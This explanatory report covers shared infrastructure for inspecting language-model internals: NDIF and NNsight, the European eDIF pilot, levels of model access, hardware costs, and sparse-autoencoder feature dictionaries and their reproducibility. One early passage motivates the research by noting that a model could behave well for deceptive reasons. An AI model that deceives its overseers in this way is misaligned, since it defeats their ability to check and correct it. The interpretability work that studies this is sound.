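# Shared public infrastructure for inspecting AI model internals, and who gets access to it

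## What inspecting a model's internals requires

A large language model is a program that continues a text by computing which word is likely to come next. It does this by arithmetic on billions of stored numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, set these numbers by adjusting them step by step until the model predicted text well. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, meaning the stored numbers and the intermediate results it computes as it runs, and not only from the text it produces.

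Much of the interest in inspecting models' internals comes from AI safety. Developers mostly make models safe by training and testing their behaviour, and Barez and colleagues argue that these methods are not robust against a model that behaves well for deceptive reasons. But looking inside a large model takes equipment that few research groups own. Several groups have therefore created shared resources: servers that let many researchers use one copy of a large model, public catalogues of the concepts inside a model, common file formats, and arrangements for outsiders to examine a company's unreleased models.

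### One prompt, start to finish

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with about eight billion stored numbers. Given the prompt "The Louvre is located in the city of", the model continues with "Paris". Llama is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The steps below follow *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

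Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, by looking up its row in a large table called the embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a feed-forward block. The attention heads move information between positions. For every position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then adds the weighted sum of their transformed vectors to the vector at that position. This is how information about the Louvre can reach the word "of" at the end. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. Since both operations add to the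 vector and never replace it, researchers call the running total the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is therefore about 7.4 times as likely. Here "Paris" has the highest logit.

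The numbers in those matrices are the model's weights, or parameters, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. The vectors the model computes during a run are its activations, which are lost when the run ends unless somebody saves them. A gradient is a rate of change, such as how much the logit for "Paris" would rise if one activation rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and interpretability researchers use them to estimate which words in the prompt or parts of the network an answer is most sensitive to.

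Leaving aside a normalisation step, the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every attention head and feed-forward block. The logit for "Paris" is therefore a sum of one contribution from each of these, and a researcher can read off how much each component contributed directly to that answer. This doesn't capture indirect effects, where one component changes what a later one does. The researcher has to intervene in the model's run to measure those.

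### Changing an activation

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues run the Louvre prompt alongside a second one, "The Colosseum is located in the city of". They interfere at the sixth layer by replacing the activation at the last token of "Louvre" with the activation at the last token of "Colosseum". The remaining layers run as usual, and the model now completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome".

Researchers call this kind of intervention activation patching. Changing one vector changed the answer, while the prompt and the weights stayed the same, so in this case that vector at that layer carries whatever the later layers use to pick the city. Someone who sees only the model's answers cannot learn this, however many questions they ask.

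A second experiment separated two explanations that predict the same output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, the researchers used a catalogue of 30 million features, each a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They suppressed the group of features for Texas and switched on the group for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This showed that the model uses a step representing the state to get from Dallas to the answer, although the researchers also found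 a shortcut that links Dallas to Austin directly.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model does. Working on internals is also not always the best way to change a model's behaviour. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites AxBench, a benchmark on which plain prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering a model. The better argument for inspection is probably that it can explain and check behaviour, as in the Dallas case.

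### Open models, closed models and degrees of access

Anyone with the hardware can repeat the Louvre experiment because it used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose trained weights anyone may download and run. The Dallas experiment used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. Anthropic keeps the weights and sells use of the model over the internet, so only its own staff, or people it lets in, can repeat that experiment. A company can offer both kinds of model. OpenAI keeps its GPT flagships closed but released open weights under the name gpt-oss in August 2025.

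Open weights are also less than open source, which in Lambert's usage includes the training data and code as well. Few developers release all of these. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Researchers can patch an activation without the training data and code, but both matter to anyone who wants to know why the model learned a feature.

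There are several levels of access between downloading everything and only typing questions. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, name these levels using terms from software testing and add two terms, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box". The last column of the table applies their scheme to the Louvre experiment.

| Access | What the user gets | Could the user run the Louvre experiment? |
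|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | No |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities of candidate words | Usually not; seeing a number is not the same as being able to change it |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, but no copy of its weights | Yes |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune (train the model further) | Yes |
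| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, results of internal tests | No; these are facts about the model, not the model itself |

The third row matters most for shared facilities. A researcher can do nearly everything interpretability requires without holding the weights, provided that someone else holds them and runs the researcher's code. This is a form of structured access, the general term for using a model through a controlled interface.

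### Weights, memory, software, features

Suppose the weights are free to download. The next obstacle is memory. A model runs at a reasonable speed only if its weights sit in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), and developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. The sum is short:

- 70 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes
- 1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000 gigabytes, or 2 terabytes

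The research-grade GPUs that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention, Nvidia's A100 and H100, have up to 80 gigabytes of memory each. A 70-billion-parameter model fits on two of them with 20 gigabytes to spare. A trillion-parameter model fills 25, which in practice means four eight-GPU servers. Models of that size are no longer unusual. Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would need 28 GPUs.

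These are the minimums for only loading the model. Gradients for every weight take the same amount of memory as the weights, so fine-tuning all of a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 280 gigabytes for weights and gradients alone. Saved activations also take up space. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so saving one vector per layer takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for a million tokens. Storing each weight in one byte would halve the memory needed to load the model, but it would also slightly alter the numbers being studied.

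The third requirement is software. If the model fits on one machine, the code is simple. A researcher attaches a short function, called a hook, to a named place in the network, and the function reads or overwrites the values passing through. When a model is split across several machines, the experiment's code also has to account for how the weights are divided. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues regard this engineering burden as an obstacle even for scientists who have the GPUs.

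Last, an experiment like the Dallas one needs a catalogue of features. Researchers usually make one by training a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, on many saved activations, then having another language model label each entry. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), the cost of GPU time for training and of commercial models for labelling keeps academic groups from adopting these methods and from reproducing each other's results. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) says more generally that most academic labs cannot afford to run the necessary experiments on large open models.

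### Which models researchers have studied

If cost holds researchers back, they should be studying smaller and weaker models than the ones they could download. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested this using the 411 works that Ferrando and colleagues cite in their primer. They excluded surveys, tutorials, works without experiments on a model, papers from before 2019, and papers that used only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest model studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects on which guessing earns about 25%.

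Of the papers published since February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%. A small group studied models that scored above 70%. In 2019–2020 the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Most researchers had not moved to the better open models that had become available, and the study concludes that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason.

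The sample is the reference list of a single primer from May 2024, so it excludes later papers. Some of the MMLU scores are guesses based on models of similar size, because nobody had published a score for models of the BERT type (BERT is a small language model that Google released in 2018). A paper that appeared in spring 2023 may describe experiments from 2022. The comparison also comes from the team behind NDIF, which was arguing for its own remedy, a service that runs researchers' experiments on a shared copy of a large model. And some people study small models on purpose. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* grants that simplified settings are valuable as controlled testbeds, but warns that the insights may not transfer to realistic ones. These caveats don't eliminate the tenfold gap in size, but they leave open how much of it better infrastructure would close.

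*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a later review of one part of the field, shows a similar pattern. It covers 337 articles, up to July 2025, on what language models know about syntax. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Cost is only part of the reason. The review attributes the heavy use of BERT to its early availability, strong performance and suitability for many questions, and its total includes older papers and studies that looked only at outputs. Only 19% of the studies used interventions.

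### How far open models trail closed ones

The 2024 survey also found that the best open models were well behind the best closed ones, but that finding is now out of date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. For each major open-weight release, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched that release's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to when the open weights became public.

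On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323, about 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Earlier lags at release were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, which don't look like a steady trend.

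Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a lag of six to seven months on skills relevant to hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The most likely reason for the difference is that developers, knowingly or not, train towards the public tests, in which case the shorter estimates somewhat understate the lag.

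Even if open models lag closed ones by ten months, the supply of capable open models looks like a smaller obstacle than it did in 2024. A researcher with enough GPUs could today inspect the internals of a model that scores about as well as the best closed model of early September. Finding the GPUs is the hard part, because open models that score this well can have a trillion parameters or more.

The comparison leaves out private models, and Raschka notes that companies may have had some at these levels earlier. A matching score also does not make Kimi a copy of Claude. Barez and colleagues list universality, the idea that different networks learn similar features, among the field's core hypotheses. Since it is still a hypothesis, finding out what happens inside Claude requires inspecting Claude itself.

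Some of this equipment is easier to share than the rest. Many researchers can use one loaded copy of a model, but they have to queue. A feature catalogue is expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy. Software is just as cheap to copy, but somebody has to repair it whenever a new model breaks it. The owner of a closed model can let others use the weights without handing them over, or can refuse. Anyone planning shared infrastructure has to decide which of these things researchers should hold in common, who should pay for them, and who should set the rules.

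## Running experiments on a shared copy of a large model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open-weight models loaded on GPUs and runs experiments that researchers send to it over the internet. A team at Northeastern University in Boston built the service, the US National Science Foundation funds it, and its GPUs are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free Python library from the same team. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up 140 gigabytes, while the instructions for swapping one vector fit in a few lines of code, so researchers transfer much less data by sending the experiment to the model than by downloading the model.

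### From a laptop to the server and back

According to NDIF's *Get Started*, a new user installs NNsight, registers for a free key and can then work from an online notebook. The code below repeats the Louvre experiment on NDIF's copy of Llama 3.1 8B.

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

# Fetch the model's outline (layer names and shapes), not its weights
model = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

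# Send both runs to NDIF as a single request
with model.session(remote=True):

    # Run 1: copy the vector at the last token of "Colosseum"
    with model.trace("The Colosseum is located in the city of"):
        rome = model.model.layers[5].output[0][:, -7, :]

    # Run 2: paste it over the vector at the last token of "Louvre"
    with model.trace("The Louvre is located in the city of"):
        model.model.layers[5].output[0][:, -7, :] = rome
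        # Keep only the number of the highest-scoring token
        answer = model.lm_head.output[0][-1].argmax(dim=-1).save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(answer))
```

Both prompts have six tokens after the name of the building, so position −7, counting from the end, is the last token of the name in each. Layer 5 is the sixth layer because numbering in Python starts at zero. If the patch works as it did in the original experiment, the last line prints "Rome".

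The call to `LanguageModel` fetches the outline from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open weights. Some developers make people ask for permission before downloading. NDIF uses this permission step as its access check for each model, since a user who cannot download the outline cannot send a request.

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, NNsight records the indented lines as an intervention graph before running them. This graph is a set of operations with arrows showing which result feeds into which. The model's own computation is also a graph, and two kinds of arrow connect it to the researcher's. A getter carries a value, such as the Colosseum vector at the sixth layer, out of the model and into the researcher's graph. A setter carries a value back into the model, as when that vector overwrites the one for the Louvre. The combined graph must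 not contain a loop, so a researcher can't change layer 6 using a value that the model only computes at layer 20 of the same run.

NNsight then writes the graph out as text and sends it to NDIF's web server, which queues it for the right model. If that model is too big for one GPU, each GPU holds a slice of the weights and receives the whole graph. When the experiment uses a vector split across several GPUs, the server gathers the pieces, applies the researcher's operation to the complete vector and splits the result again. The researcher writes the same code whether the model runs on one GPU or eight, which removes most of the engineering work that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues saw as an obstacle.

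The server returns only the values that the researcher has marked with `.save()`, which here is a single integer. The second run can use the Colosseum vector without it being sent to the laptop, and the server then discards it along with everything else that wasn't saved. Grouping both runs into one session also means the researcher waits in the queue only once.

According to NNsight's guide, recent versions of the library cut the indented block out of the researcher's program, compile it and run it as ordinary Python in a separate thread, alongside the model. When the code reads a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model has computed that layer. Researchers can therefore use normal `if` statements and loops on real values. However, code that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 in the same run now gets stuck, because the model has already passed layer 2.

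### Many users, one model

Running several people's experiments on one copy of a model, called co-tenancy, provides most of the savings but is risky. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast NDIF with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that runs whatever code a researcher attaches to a model. Because one person's code could interfere with another's, every Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive.

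An intervention graph is safer because it contains only operations that the server recognises. It changes activations for one run and leaves the stored weights alone, so the next user gets the original model. This safety argument is weaker now that NNsight runs users' Python directly. NDIF's technical guide, updated in January 2026, includes a whitelist of Python modules for remote runs, which presumably limits what a user's code can reach on the server.

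In the version tested in the paper, users took turns on the loaded model, and each request ran as a separate pass through the network. The team planned to combine several users' prompts into one batch, in which each user's code could access only that user's rows. That should raise capacity a good deal, since a GPU can usually process a few extra short prompts in one pass with little extra time.

A load test measured response times when users take turns on a shared model. It simulated between 1 and 100 users of Llama 3.1 8B on one 48-gigabyte GPU, each sending a prompt of at most 24 tokens and saving the output of one randomly chosen layer. As the number of users grew, the median response time rose roughly linearly and response times varied more. These requests were very light, but a long training job delays everyone queued behind it.

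### What the benchmarks measured

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared running NNsight code on NDIF with running the same code on a university cluster. The code performed activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts from a standard test set that requires the model to work out which of two people a sentence refers to.

| | Cluster, 8B model | NDIF, 8B model | Cluster, 70B model | NDIF, 70B model |
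|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model ready | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |
| One patching run | 0.33 s | 1.00 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

NDIF wins on the first row because it has loaded the weights in advance. It loses on the second because each request has to cross the internet. For someone who wants to run one experiment on the 70B model, 3 seconds is much better than 46. For someone who already has the GPUs and plans many runs, the advantage eventually reverses:

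- 70B model: (43.6 − 0.7) ÷ (2.37 − 1.99) ≈ 114 runs (using the unrounded times)
- 8B model: (6.0 − 0.5) ÷ (1.00 − 0.33) ≈ 8 runs

The cluster has caught up after that many separate requests. Bundling runs into sessions would raise these numbers because it would require fewer round trips.

The team repeated the comparison with eight sizes of OPT, an older family of models from Meta. Going through NDIF added 0.3 to 0.9 seconds to a run, with no steady trend across most of the sizes. This made runs about 26 times as slow for the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, and 45% slower for the largest, which has 66 billion. However, the cluster took almost 24 seconds to load the largest model's weights.

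These measurements leave out the wait for a cluster to allocate GPUs, which many researchers would notice most. Including that wait would favour NDIF, though including time spent in a busy NDIF queue would favour the cluster. The table is therefore a fair guide to the time taken by loading and network traffic, but a poor guide to how long a researcher's work takes overall.

On the cluster, NNsight and three other packages took about the same time to run the same patching experiments. One of them, TransformerLens, took roughly three times as long to load a model, probably because it first converts the weights into a standard layout.

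Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, has volunteers each host a few layers and passes activations between their machines. It and NDIF performed about equally on plain text prediction, but NDIF was much faster for activation patching. To change an activation, a Petals user has to download it, edit it on their own machine and send it back, while NDIF makes the edit on the server and can return just a score.

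One vector from Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 16 kilobytes, so a batch of 32 prompts with 20 tokens each produces about 10 megabytes of vectors at every layer. The network in the Petals test carried about 60 megabytes per second. At that speed, downloading one layer's vectors and sending them back would take about a third of a second, and an experiment that edits all 80 layers would spend nearly half a minute on transfers.

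The NDIF team ran both systems privately on a single GPU, so the test compares the two designs. It doesn't measure how Petals would perform across a real swarm of volunteers' machines, though the extra hops between machines are unlikely to make it faster.

### What NDIF runs now

NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* announced that NDIF would use DeltaAI, the centre's new cluster for AI work. NDIF now names a sister machine, Delta, instead. By mid-2026, NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, listed one server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and six servers with four A40s each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an A40 has 48, so the H200 server has about 1,130 gigabytes in total and the 24 older A40s have about 1,150.

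The same page marks Llama 3.1 70B and 8B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm". These labels most likely mean "loaded" and "ready to load". The sizes fit that reading, because the H200 server can hold either warm model but not both. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and DeepSeek R1 needs 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Users can also request other models on demand, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell as examples.

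This is a big step up from the small models that most interpretability papers studied, but it still falls short of the best open models of late 2026. The Llama 3.1 models date from July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025. Amazon Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, would need 2,200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That is nearly all of NDIF's GPU memory, which is split between two very different kinds of GPU. Even at one byte per weight, the model would fill the H200 server and leave almost no room for activations. Sharing a copy means that each lab doesn't need its own GPUs, but somebody still has to buy enough GPUs for that copy, and NDIF doesn't have the hardware for the largest current models.

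According to the home page, more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight, and the project's online chat has over 1,200 members. These numbers overstate the use of the shared servers, since NNsight also runs on a lab's own machines and papers that used it there are counted too. An earlier NDIF list, titled "Research Using NDIF", had 32 papers. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes Workbench, a browser tool, as a way to run experiments on the hosted models without programming.

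### The European pilot

NDIF's server software is public, so other institutions can run the same service on their own GPUs. Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany tried this from 12 May to 25 June 2025, with advice from the NDIF team. The pilot, called the European Deep Inference Fabric, was part of a master's programme (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025, *eDIF*).

The main server had eight Nvidia RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 gigabytes each. The team gave free access to 16 of 29 applicants. These researchers, from seven countries, used the server for activation patching, training small classifiers on activations, and similar work. Requests were few in mid-May but exceeded 700 on one day in late June, and most succeeded. On a five-point scale, users gave the system an average of 4.2 for being easy to learn and use, and 4.0 for being intuitive.

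The problems are more informative than the ratings, because anyone who sets up a similar service will probably meet them.

Some users waited up to 30 minutes to download their activations, and several asked for compressed results. Models occasionally froze, especially under heavy load, and a model split across several GPUs sometimes crashed when an experiment tried to read its weights. Users had to notice failed requests themselves and resend them.

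The server also wasted memory, because two models could not share a GPU. It gave one GPU to GPT-2 small, two to an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and five to a 70-billion-parameter version, which used up all eight. At two bytes per weight, GPT-2 small fills about a quarter of a gigabyte of its 48-gigabyte GPU, and the three models together need about 158 of the server's 384 gigabytes. Some of the rest is necessary working space, but no other model could use the almost empty GPU that held GPT-2. The team had no tool for estimating how many GPUs a model needs, so they found out by trial and error.

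The team then tried to run the service on a supercomputer at Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen, which offered eight AMD GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Most of the code needed only minor changes to move from Nvidia's software to AMD's. The operating rules were harder to deal with. They forbid Docker, the packaging system that NDIF relies on, because it requires administrator rights that can't be given to every user of a shared machine. Heithoff and colleagues had to rebuild the core of the service with a different tool, Apptainer. Supercomputer users also get GPUs only for a fixed period, whereas a service like NDIF has to keep running so that it can respond to requests at any time. A supercomputer centre hosting one has to set GPUs aside permanently, which conflicts with how it normally keeps its machines in use.

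Heithoff and colleagues conclude that a European service is viable. The pilot supports this only to the extent that a small university got NDIF's software running and outsiders used it. It provides much less evidence about whether the service made research faster or better.

The paper notes that few participants gave feedback. About half of those who did estimated that eDIF saved them 10–30% of their time, 33% said 30–50%, and one person said more than 50%. Those shares fit three, two and one out of six people, and the paper's other percentages, such as the 83.3% who had partly adopted the tools in their work, also fit a group of six. If there were six respondents, they made up little more than a third of the participants. The participants had volunteered, and the team had chosen their projects partly because they suited the server. Nobody checked the estimated savings by running the same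 experiments elsewhere.

The peak of 700 requests in a day may not have been heavy use. If each request took as long as NDIF's patching run on the 70B model, they would have occupied the server for about 28 minutes. The peak also came just before the project ended, when people had a deadline. A six-week pilot can't show whether researchers would keep using the service, or whether the university could keep it running after the students who built it graduated.

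Most requests in the pilot went to GPT-2 and the 8B model, and only occasional ones to the 70B model. This is the most awkward finding for the case for sharing, because GPT-2 small runs on an ordinary laptop and the 8B model fits on one good GPU. Participants may have been testing their code on small models before scaling up, as NDIF recommends, or the 70B model may have been too slow or unstable. Either way, the pilot is weak evidence of demand for large models, even though it was built because people lacked access to them.

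### When sharing beats renting or applying

A researcher who doesn't use a shared copy can rent GPUs by the hour from a cloud company or apply for time on a general supercomputer. Either option gives the researcher full control of the machine but leaves them to load the model and handle the engineering. Renting is quick, but the researcher pays for every hour, even when the GPUs are idle. Supercomputer time is usually free to academics. NCSA's DeltaAI, where researchers have to request an allocation, has 608 chips that each include a 96-gigabyte H100, far more than NDIF has.

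Exploratory interpretability work suits a shared copy because each researcher leaves the GPUs idle most of the time. If a researcher spends four hours trying out ideas on Llama 3.1 70B and makes 100 runs of two seconds each, the GPUs compute for 200 seconds out of 14,400, or 1.4% of the time. They sit idle while the researcher reads results and edits code, but a cloud company charges for all four hours.

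72 people who worked like this could theoretically keep one copy of the model busy all the time, but they need some slack because requests arrive irregularly. Under the standard queueing formula for random arrivals, the average wait is ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) times the average run length, where ρ is the share of the time the server is busy. With 36 such researchers, the server is busy half the time and the average wait is 2 seconds. With 65 the wait is 19 seconds, and with 71 it is almost two and a half minutes. So a shared copy can serve several dozen people with hardly any delay, but a few more users can make it very slow when the server is nearly always busy. Long jobs make this worse, which is why Heithoff and colleagues plan quotas or reserved time slots for a larger version of eDIF.

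Sharing works best when the model is too big for the researcher's own GPUs, the runs are short and the results are small. It also needs enough people to want the same model. If only one lab is studying an unusual model, it gains little from sharing, because the service has to load the model specially and the GPUs sit idle between the lab's requests. For a model that fits on one GPU, the main benefit is convenience. For thousands of runs in a row, a machine the researcher already has does better in the benchmarks. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) reports that NNsight now works with vLLM, a popular program for running language models quickly on one's own GPUs, which makes using one's own machine more attractive.

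The amount of data that has to leave the server often determines whether a remote experiment is practical. Downloading the 1.3 terabytes of activations from a million tokens of Llama 3.1 70B would take six hours at 60 megabytes per second, the speed in the Petals test. Users can avoid much of this transfer by doing more of the work on the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code that trains a linear probe (a simple classifier or predictor that takes activations as input) on Llama 3.1 405B and returns only the finished probe. Training a sparse autoencoder remotely is harder because it needs far more activations and would occupy the shared model for much longer. Users of eDIF complained that the service had no built-in support for it.

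## Making a feature dictionary

The eDIF users who asked for built-in support for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) wanted to make their own feature dictionaries. Researchers use these dictionaries because single neurons, the individual numbers that a feed-forward block computes, are often hard to interpret. The same neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a particular mix of many numbers, and these directions overlap slightly. An SAE is meant to recover the directions from examples of the model's activations.

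### The equations

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x of d numbers and a dictionary of m features, the original design is:

```
f    = ReLU( W_enc · (x − b_dec) + b_enc )      strength of each feature (m numbers)
x̂    = W_dec · f + b_dec                        rebuilt activation (d numbers)
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)
```

The encoder compares the activation with each feature and computes that feature's strength. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, which is one column of `W_dec`, by its strength and adds up the results.

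Training adjusts the two matrices and the two lists of offsets (`b_enc` and `b_dec`) to reduce the average loss. The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum of the strengths is a penalty that discourages using many features at once, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The standard recipe also fixes the length of every decoder column at 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns long.

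Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With k = 50, an activation of several thousand numbers becomes a list of 50 features and their strengths. Training does not name the features, so they are labeled afterwards based on the texts that activate each one.

The two matrices have dm numbers each and the offsets have m and d, so an SAE has 2dm + m + d parameters. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot with about a trillion parameters, has activations of 7,168 numbers. A dictionary of 65,536 features for one of its layers would need:

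- 2 × 7,168 × 65,536 + 65,536 + 7,168 = 939,596,800 parameters

That is about 0.94 billion values, or 1.9 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone can download a file of that size, but making the dictionary takes far more data.

### Harvesting activations from a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company collected SAE training data from Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful SAE on a smaller model, but that a model this large needs billions. It saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, roughly half of English Wikipedia.

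Simply attaching a hook and saving the results would have been too slow, so Goodfire modified SGLang, a program for running large models at high speed. SGLang gets its speed partly by joining unrelated texts into one batch and cutting long texts into chunks, so the activations don't come out sorted by document. Goodfire's version copied them to a spare area of GPU memory so that the model could keep running. Separate processes then moved the data off the GPU, sorted it back into documents and wrote it to disk. The model only read existing text, which is much faster than generating it because a GPU can process all the tokens of a document together but has to generate new ones one at a time.

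Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs. The cost follows from that:

- 3 billion tokens ÷ 14,000 per second ≈ 214,000 seconds, or 59.5 hours on one node
- 59.5 hours × 8 GPUs ≈ 476 GPU-hours

Ten nodes finish the job in six hours. If a GPU-hour costs $3, the harvest costs about $1,400, which a university lab with the engineers to do it could easily afford.

At two bytes per number, the activations would fill 43 terabytes, but Goodfire compressed them to about 33. If a terabyte costs $20 a month, storing them costs $660 a month, so by the third month storage has cost more than the computation. Training the SAE costs little by comparison. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 12 hours. Labelling the features and repeating failed runs would add to the cost.

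All these figures are for one layer, and Kimi K2 has 61. Google DeepMind worked at a much larger scale with Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries and related tools for every size of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to its December 2025 announcement, the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. That is over 3,000 times as much data as Goodfire's harvest, and as many parameters as a thousand SAEs of the size worked out above. Qwen Scope provides dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models. The part that Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, list on the public website Neuronpedia covers only one middle layer in each of the models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, but the complete release may be larger.

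Some of this expense may be unnecessary. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on three models with up to 8 billion parameters, and compared training sets of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one of 500 million. To measure reconstruction, they put the rebuilt activations back into the model and checked its predictions. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens did only modestly worse than those trained on 500 million. On several other tests, including how well a language model could describe the features, the smaller training sets sometimes gave better results.

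Ghosh and colleagues showed that an SAE can be trained with less storage and less data, but the model still had to process all the text, because they discarded activations only after the model had computed them. The result may not carry over to a model a hundred times larger, and reconstruction is only one of a dictionary's uses.

### Whether a second run finds the same features

The entries in a lasting public feature dictionary should describe the model, rather than accidents of one sparse autoencoder (SAE) training run. Repeated runs should therefore find the same features, just as two laboratories sequencing the same DNA expect the same result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

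Two SAEs could contain the same features in a different order, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

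Ghosh and colleagues used a similar matching procedure to compare SAEs that had seen different amounts of data.

| Study | Model | What differed between the two SAEs | Matching features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Random seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Random seed | 30% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 5 million or 500 million tokens | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 50 million or 500 million tokens | 29% |

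Two SAEs can rebuild activations almost equally well yet share hardly any features. Training more SAEs turns up matches for the unshared features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features are meaningful. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The nearest available match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Features that appeared in more runs had better labels on average, but anyone who trains a single SAE probably misses a number of meaningful features that they would have found with another seed.

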